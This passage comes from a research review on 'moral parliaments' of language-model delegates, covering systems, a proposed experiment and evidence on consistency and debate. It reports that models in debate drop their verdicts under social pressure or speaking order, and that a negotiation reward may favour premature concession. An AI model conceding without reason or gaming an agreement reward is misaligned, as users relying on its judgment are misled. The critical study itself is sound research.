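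The personas can persuade one another, but they can't trade votes because they face only one decision. Unlike Newberry and Ord's delegates, they also can't add a fifth policy. Zohny suggests that later versions could let personas propose amendments and new options.

### Parliaments built in 2026

A more recent project, the *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, has six delegates. Five represent Kantian ethics, consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics and the Kyoto School, a Japanese philosophical movement. The sixth represents the "cosmic host", meaning norms that distant civilisations might follow to cooperate without contact. The designers varied this delegate's voting weight from 0% to 90%.

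The delegates wrote a set of principles for an artificial superintelligence. According to *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a write-up of the project, they started from a 37-clause text based on an early constitution that Anthropic described for its models. Each delegate proposed an amendment to every clause, 222 in total. A synthesis step then merged the amendments into one document, using a credence in the cosmic host of either 10% or 90%.

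In a vote, a 10% credence counts as one vote in ten, but in a synthesis, the model that writes the final document has to decide how to reflect that credence in the text. It could give the cosmic host a tenth of the sentences, a short qualification in every clause or nothing at all. That decision could affect the result as much as the delegates' proposals do.

The designers gave the finished constitutions to several models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and tested them on 30 scenarios where reasoning about the cosmic host and ordinary alignment reasoning would lead to different choices. They measured how far each constitution shifted the models' choices compared with no constitution. This can show whether models follow a document written by a parliament, but not whether that document is better than one a single model would have written.

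*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) has more direct evidence about compromise, although its agents speak for stakeholders rather than moral theories. Three agents debate a dilemma, and a moderator can combine their ideas. The researchers tried increasingly directive versions of the procedure:

- When agents could propose new actions and the moderator could suggest a synthesis, they reached full consensus in 9% of debates. The moderator produced a coherent synthesis in 82% of debates, but the agents did not unite behind it on their own.
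- When the moderator presented the synthesis to them, no agent rejected it outright and at least two of the three agreed in every debate. Full consensus fell to 0%, because each agent wanted a different change.
- When the moderator put the requested changes into a single proposal and the agents could only accept or reject it, they reached full consensus in 78 of 82 debates (95.1%).

On average, the final proposals addressed, in some form, 2.98 of the three changes the agents had requested. Of a further 60 debates on generated scenarios, 38 needed the final stages, and 35 of those 38 ended in consensus.

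The consensus rate rose from 0% to 95.1% because the procedure changed, so the rate alone is a poor measure of how well delegates negotiate. An agent that can only accept or reject will accept anything it prefers to the consequences of rejection. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, those consequences are clear because delegates compare each deal with the lottery. A developer could borrow the moderator and the combined proposal from *Narration-of-Thought*, but would also have to tell each delegate what it could expect if it refused.

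Other systems have some parts of a parliament. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) reports 600 debates about scarce hospital resources, using 50 groups of eight patients and six ethical settings. In each debate, an agent aligned with an ethical framework, such as care ethics, faced one without that alignment. The paper argues that fairness comes from the debate rather than from either agent, and that negotiated compromises avoid the problem posed by Arrow's theorem.

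The debates may well have produced good compromises, but the theorem would still apply because it covers rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. A procedure that does well on 50 groups of patients can still produce cyclic rankings or let irrelevant options affect the result on others. Pairing an aligned agent with an unaligned one also doesn't show what happens when two moral theories negotiate.

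*KITA AI* (2026) describes a public-policy system whose agents each have a demographic identity and an ethical framework. If the agents fail to agree, the system reports that as a result instead of forcing a majority decision. Users can choose the indicators for judging the outcome. This suits officials who want to see where people disagree, but a daughter deciding whether to talk to her father tonight would still need a rule for what to do when the delegates disagree.

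*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models to negotiate between conflicting instructions. One instruction is to base a plan on a philosophy such as Stoicism or utilitarianism, while others are practical preferences such as spending as little as possible. Such training might help agents like those in *Narration-of-Thought*, which rarely united behind a compromise on their own. But a model that learns to give up a preference for low spending might also learn to give up a moral prohibition too easily.

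A parliament can also represent people directly. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study AI-delegated deliberation, in which agents deliberate on behalf of individual users. Such an agent can ask its user whether it has understood her view, which a delegate for a theory such as Kantianism cannot do. Clatterbuck's *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* (2025) applies Rethink Priorities' tool to questions such as whether to fund medicines for patients in immediate danger or air filters that would prevent future infections. The tool's delegates represent worldviews and do not argue with one another.

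### How the systems compare with the original rules

The table sets four of these systems beside the rules that Newberry and Ord proposed. The last column refers to the debates in *Narration-of-Thought*.

| | Newberry–Ord rules | Automated Parliaments | ADEPT | Cosmic Host parliament | Debates with a moderator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seats by credence | Yes | Credences weight the scores | No, equal votes | One delegate's weight varies | No, one vote each |
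| Negotiation | Yes, including vote trading | Delegates edit answers in turn | Rebuttals but no trades | Separate amendments, then a synthesis | Proposals and requested changes |
| New compromise options | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belief in a lottery | Yes | An aim, but not in the procedure | No | No | No |
| Final decision | Option with the most votes | Answer with the highest weighted score | Secret ballot | Document from the synthesis step | Accept or reject one proposal |
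| Comparison with a simpler method | Arguments only | Evaluators only | None | Models without a constitution | Simpler versions of the procedure |

None of the four systems tells its delegates that a lottery will decide, so a majority has no selfish reason to bargain. A language model might compromise anyway because training has made it agreeable, but the minority's influence would then depend on the majority's goodwill rather than on the rules.

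None of the comparisons in the last row tests a complete parliament against MEC, so it is still an open question whether negotiation between language models leads to better recommendations than asking each delegate for scores and adding them up.

### An experiment that would test a full parliament

An experiment on this question would use the same model, cases and credences for each of four methods.

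- **Single model:** One prompt describes the theories and their credences, and asks for the best recommendation, including options the user hasn't mentioned.
- **MEC:** Delegates score the user's options, and the weighted sum decides.
- **MEC with proposals:** Each delegate can add an option before the scoring, but the delegates do not negotiate.
- **Full parliament:** Delegates propose options, make binding deals and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide. The option with the most votes wins.

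The third method is the most important control, because if the parliament beat ordinary MEC, the reason might be only that its delegates thought of better options. Testing a version of the parliament whose delegates knew that a plurality would decide the vote would show whether the belief in a lottery makes any difference.

For a fair comparison, the single model would also need a similar amount of computation. With three delegates, an Automated Parliament uses three calls to write the answers, six to modify them and nine to score them, or 18 in total. A single model that answered once would be at a disadvantage, so the researchers should let it draft, criticise and revise its answer over a similar number of calls.

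The comparison would need cases where the methods should disagree. The original Diagnosis case can't distinguish MEC from the parliament, because both recommend asking. Tripling every welfare score would separate them, because MEC would switch to recommending silence while faithful delegates would still agree on asking. Greaves's meat-eating example would probably separate them too.

Ordinary questions would produce too few disagreements. If raters preferred one method's advice in 60% of the cases where two methods differed, an experiment would need about 194 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% significance level. If MEC and the parliament disagreed as rarely as the sum and product rules did on the everyday acts that Moore and colleagues examined (about 1.5% of cases), it would take about 13,000 ordinary cases to produce that many disagreements.

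The researchers would also need a measure of success that did not favour one method from the start. Judging recommendations by their credence-weighted total would favour MEC with proposals, which maximises that total. Using the Nash product would favour bargaining for the same reason. It would be fairer to have specialists in each theory rate the recommendations without knowing which method produced them, and to report the ratings for each theory separately. Other raters could judge whether the advice would help the person who asked.

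The researchers would need to run each case several times and vary the order in which the delegates speak, because speaking order and pressure to conform can affect a debate between models. They should also save the delegates' private scores from before and after the negotiation. If the welfare delegate's score for a compromise rose from 2 to 7 with no new facts or arguments about the father's welfare, the agreement probably came about because the delegate had drifted from its theory. If its scores stayed the same and it accepted the compromise in return for something it valued more, the delegates would have made the kind of trade the parliamentary model describes.

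## Do language-model delegates represent their theories and reach real compromises?

A parliament of language models needs four things from its delegates:

- Each delegate judges options by its own theory.
- It gives the same judgment when someone describes the same case in different words.
- It gives way because it gets something in return or learns something relevant, not because of who spoke first.
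- Together, the delegates can find new options that are good by the standards of several theories.

Researchers have mostly studied these abilities separately, and often in models that did not represent any theory.

### Judging by a single theory

MoReBench, a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 scoring criteria. A judge model reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The benchmark uses five ethical frameworks:

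- Kantian deontology
- act utilitarianism
- Aristotelian virtue ethics
- T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject
- David Gauthier's contractarianism, on which morality consists of the rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) summarises MoReBench's results as showing that models were partial to particular frameworks and that scaling laws did not predict how well a model reasoned about morality. Partiality would matter in a parliament because, if a model argues better for utilitarianism than for contractarianism, the utilitarian delegate could win more debates than its credence justifies.

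Huang and colleagues built on MoReBench by tracking which frameworks models use as they reason. They had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason through 1,200 scenarios in four steps, and another model divided 100 points among the five frameworks for each step. The leading framework changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and only 16% to 18% of the reasoning traces kept the same one throughout. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, where they were prompted to consider several perspectives. Contractarianism consistently got few points.

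These figures don't show that models make unfaithful delegates, because nobody had told the models to follow one theory. The leading framework at a step averaged only 24 to 29 points, and an even split would give each framework 20, so a small shift could change which framework led.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues did restrict models to one framework. They compared six OpenAI models' answers to 100 scenarios with the labels in existing datasets. With step-by-step prompts, accuracy was 60.8% when models could mix frameworks and 53.4% when they had to use one. With free-form prompts, the restriction made almost no difference (53.8% and 54.0%).

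Delegates could score lower here even if they represented their theories faithfully. The 53.4% is an average over all five frameworks, and each scenario has only one correct label. If five faithful delegates split three to two on a yes-or-no question, their average accuracy would be at most 60%. Testing fidelity would require labels for what each theory implies, which these datasets lack.

Readers may not notice when a delegate drifts from its theory. Three trained annotators gave almost identical coherence ratings of about 81 out of 100 to traces that kept one framework and traces that switched. Huang and colleagues say the rating form may have been too coarse to detect the difference.

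With open-weight models, a developer could also examine the model's internal activations. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to predict the mix of frameworks at each step. The best probes had a prediction error 17% to 22% lower than a baseline that used only the step number, which is too small an improvement for a reliable alarm. Changing the activations to make reasoning more consistent also had opposite effects on the link between consistency and accuracy in the two models they tested.

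### A more favourable reading of moral competence

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. Its philosophers listed everything a good analysis should consider, whereas the models wrote ordinary answers, which would naturally leave some points out. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write lists of criteria too, and checked how much of the philosophers' content these lists covered in 100 cases.

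| Model | Score for an ordinary answer | Philosophers' content covered by the model's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' lists also contained many points that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models and 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model had raised and 2,542 that only the philosophers had raised. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

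This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a case, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the philosophers' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. Delegates also need to know which considerations to leave out, since a Kantian delegate that lists every relevant consequence may give those consequences weight they don't have under its theory.

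The result suggests that a developer could inexpensively improve the delegates by having each one list what matters according to its theory before it scores the options, and having a specialist in that theory check a sample of the lists.

### The same case in different words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how easily language models' moral verdicts change. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judge 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The researchers changed how the posts were written and, for a smaller sample, how they asked for a verdict.

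| Change | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
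| Removing the instructions altogether | 55.0% |

Some of this is ordinary randomness. When a model judged the same unchanged post three times, its verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases on average, so the surface edits had no clear effect beyond this randomness. The 55% is probably too high, because many answers given without instructions contained no verdict and a classifier had to assign one. Retelling the story is the most worrying change to the text, since it should make no moral difference. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all of them preserved the original conflict.

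Verdicts were least stable where blame was shared. Across all the changes to the text, models abandoned 54% of their verdicts that no one was at fault and 9% of their verdicts that only the other party was at fault. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong.

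Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test, so they were not clearly more stable. Newer models might do better.

If the two delegates in the Diagnosis case were as sensitive to point of view as these models, and changed their judgments independently, rewriting the daughter's account would change at least one delegate's judgment 43% of the time. Even a small change could alter the ranking under MEC, which places asking the father above telling him everything only if the welfare delegate scores asking above 4.5. The delegate currently gives asking a 6.

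Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, came closer to testing delegates. They wrote three prompts for each combination of four scenarios and three schools of thought (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics), and gave them to three small models. The researchers then translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted, and looked for contradictions between answers from the same school.

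They report contradictions in up to 78% of cases, but that figure comes from 7 of the 9 pairs of answers to a single scenario, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Over all scenarios and models, their tables imply contradictions in 18% of pairs: 9 of 36 for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics.

Even this may overstate the inconsistency. One deontological prompt for the dementia scenario described the lie as a violation of the duty to be truthful. Another described telling the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both ended with the question of whether "this" was morally correct, but "this" meant lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second. The researchers counted Llama's two answers as contradictory, although in both it allowed that a compassionate lie could be justified.

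The example also shows why "judge this as a deontologist" is too vague an instruction for a delegate. A deontologist can recognise both a duty of truthfulness and a duty to protect, and must then say which prevails. The developer has to specify a version of the theory, or divide the theory's credence between several versions. Otherwise the user's wording may determine which duty the delegate applies.

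Developers could make the advice more stable by rewriting every case in a standard form and averaging each delegate's scores over several versions. Averaging would reduce random variation, but a standard form can introduce bias. For example, the verdict-first prompt produced verdicts blaming the narrator alone in 38% of cases, compared with 9% for models without instructions.

### Concessions that depend on the model

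Delegates that judge consistently on their own may still change their judgments in a debate. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, selected the 1,000 forum posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was at fault until they agreed or reached four rounds. The researchers ran more than 30,000 debates, including additional tests on open-weight models.

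In one arrangement, two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers before the next round. GPT-4.1 revised its initial verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41% of debates, depending on the opponent.

These percentages include debates that ended immediately because the models already agreed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 posts. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of these, or 89%, and GPT-4.1 on 6, or about 1%. They eventually agreed on 290, so at least 284 of those agreements were on GPT-4.1's original verdict.

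In a parliament, this would give some theories influence unrelated to their credence. Suppose Gemini 2.0 Flash represents the honesty theory, which has a credence of 0.6, and GPT-4.1 represents the welfare theory, which has 0.4. If the delegates debated until they agreed, and gave way as often as these models did, the welfare theory would win nearly every dispute they resolved. Swapping the two models would reverse the result. A final vote weighted by credence would not help if the honesty delegate had already adopted the welfare delegate's position.

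The developer also could not correct for this by giving GPT-4.1 a lower weight, because its behaviour depended on which model spoke first. When the models answered in turn and Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately in nearly 90% of debates. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately in only 40%. When they answered independently, the two agreed on 66% of posts.

In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's statistical model, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by an estimated 9.2. That would turn a 50% chance into about 90%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude.

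The standard prompt told models to change their verdicts if necessary, but not merely to reach consensus. When the researchers instead gave agreement the same priority as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often but did not reach agreement more often. GPT-4.1 still changed its verdicts least often.

Some evidence suggests that arguments mattered. Another model identified up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the models' values grew by 30% to 60% when they disagreed at first and later agreed, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. One model may have persuaded the other, but a model that changed its verdict for another reason would also need a new explanation, and could borrow its opponent's.

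None of the debaters represented a moral theory, and a prompt that assigned one might make them less willing to give way. The researchers ran each debate once, and newer models have replaced all three. The percentages therefore may not apply to a parliament built today, but its developer would still need to measure the same effects.

Delegates may also accept arguments that they should reject under their theory. Huang and colleagues presented persuasive challenges to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B after the models had reasoned through a scenario. The models reported at least some change of judgment in 68% of challenges when they had kept to one framework, and in 88% when they had switched frameworks. Appeals to authority changed their judgments almost every time in both groups. The groups differed most clearly when the challenge recast the case in terms of consequences, which changed 40% of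 the consistent judgments and 80% of the others. The test used only 40 reasoning traces, but these rates are high for a delegate that is supposed to hold its theory fixed.

Delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament can make a deal without changing their scores. They may revise those scores if they learn new facts about the case, but they should not do so just because another delegate is confident.

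### Training models to reach agreement

*Learning to Negotiate* used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,100 dilemmas and paired opposing instructions, such as following protocol strictly versus improvising. Two copies of Qwen3 14B negotiated for up to seven turns, and only one copy learned from the result.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether the negotiators had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, it scored the final answer from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation that ended without agreement scored 0.

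During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A different judge, GPT-5.2, then compared answers to 100 new conflicts, reading each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent judgments. It chose the trained model's resolution over the original model's in 57% to 63% of the remaining comparisons, depending on how the models generated text. The model trained with negotiation won 68% to 73% against a version trained for Collective Agency without it.

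These results show that training can change how models negotiate, but not that both sides got a better deal. The reward depended on agreement and on Collective Agency, and neither side scored the outcome by its own instructions. A model could get a higher reward by conceding sooner. The researchers acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

In one of their examples, a client tells a therapist that he committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One side wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model's answer was to guide the client to confess voluntarily, with the claim that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But the client could refuse, and the therapist would then face the original choice. GPT-5.2 still chose this answer over the original model's, and criticised the original answer for overpromising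 exoneration and leaving too much to the client.

A separate score for what happens if the client refuses would show how far the plan's expected value falls below its value if the client agrees. Suppose the justice delegate scores a confession at 9 and continued imprisonment at 0. If there is a 30% chance that the client will confess, the plan's expected value to that delegate is 2.7 rather than 9.

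### Finding options that are better for both sides

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the new options directly in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* They assembled 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. Each dilemma had two original options, plus a compromise and a "reframed" option. The compromise used a concrete rule to preserve an important aim from each side. The reframed option changed the conflict by introducing, for example, a new principle or someone the original options had ignored.

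People and models both used the two added options. People chose one of them about 61% of the time, usually the compromise. In the film-based set, both groups rarely chose either option in dilemmas about human safety, where a compromise may not protect anyone.

The researchers also compared options written by three models against options written by people with graduate-level education. The figures below are average win rates in pairwise comparisons.

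| Author | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

Expert ratings also favoured the models. GPT-5 scored 88.5 out of 100 on whether its compromises included a real trade-off mechanism, and people scored 57.8. Three philosophy specialists assessed the reframed options with a separate checklist for each theory. GPT-5 outscored people by 92.6 to 76.9 for deontology, 85.0 to 73.8 for utilitarianism and 89.1 to 72.7 for virtue ethics.

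This is the strongest evidence that language models could improve on a fixed list of options. However, it comes from single models rather than delegates who had to accept the result. The options were also only about 25 words long, and nobody tried to carry them out. GPT-5's reframed options won most often overall but were no more feasible than the ones people wrote, so a parliament should score feasibility separately.

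Checking each theory's score is necessary but not enough to establish a real compromise, because delegates can interpret the same words differently. Suppose a delegate in the Diagnosis case proposes that the daughter "be honest with her father while protecting him from distress". The honesty delegate takes this to mean telling him everything gently and scores it at 9. The welfare delegate takes it to mean sharing only what will comfort him and scores it at 8. The credence-weighted total is 8.6, well above the 6.6 for asking him how much he wants to know. But the proposal doesn't help the daughter decide whether to tell him.

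In a real compromise, the delegates agree on something the daughter could do, and each scores that same act above what it expects without a deal. Asking her father how much he wants to know passes this test. A developer could have each delegate write down what the daughter would say if her father asked whether he was dying. If the answers differ, the delegates have agreed only on wording.

### Delegates that share a model

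In many systems, one model plays every delegate, as o3 did for all six personas in ADEPT. Those delegates can still reach different moral conclusions, but they are likely to make the same factual mistakes. Suppose each of three delegates has a 20% chance of misjudging how the father will react. All three will be wrong less than 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they share every error, in which case their agreement adds no reassurance.

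Shared preferences among delegates could also be a problem. Choi and colleagues had people write the added options for 164 of their dilemmas and GPT-5 write them for the other 143. People chose an added option about equally often in the two groups (60% and 62%). Across 15 models, the average was 41% when people had written the options and 82% when GPT-5 had. The gap was about as large for models from other companies as for GPT-5.

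One explanation is that models favour options that read like a model's writing. If so, delegates might unanimously accept a compromise because of its style. But the two groups contained different dilemmas, so the options may have suited one group better. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by offering both kinds of option for the same dilemmas.

Using different models for the delegates would reduce shared errors, though not eliminate them. Pairs of the four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested gave the same verdict 71% of the time on average, with a range of 63% to 77%. Models also differ in how readily they change position, which a developer could address by running the parliament several times and rotating the models between theories. Three models can be assigned to three theories in six ways.

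Some direct evidence supports private ballots. The first round of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates worked like a private ballot because neither model could see the other's answer. This avoided the near-automatic agreement that occurred when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, but it didn't prevent GPT-4.1 from dominating later rounds. The parliament should therefore collect each delegate's scores before the debate and treat later changes as provisional until the delegate gives a reason that counts under its theory.

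Randomising the order of speakers prevents the same theory from always going first, but in a single run, chance still decides which theory gets the advantage. Running every order and combining the results would be fairer. Three delegates need six runs and five would need 120, so larger parliaments would have to use a random sample of orders.

Separate evaluators can stop delegates from assessing their own work, and Automated Parliaments uses them within each delegation. *Learning to Negotiate* used one model to give rewards and another to assess the results, but the therapist example shows that a different judge can still overlook an unresolved conflict. Choi and colleagues' checklists are a better approach because specialists assessed each theory separately.
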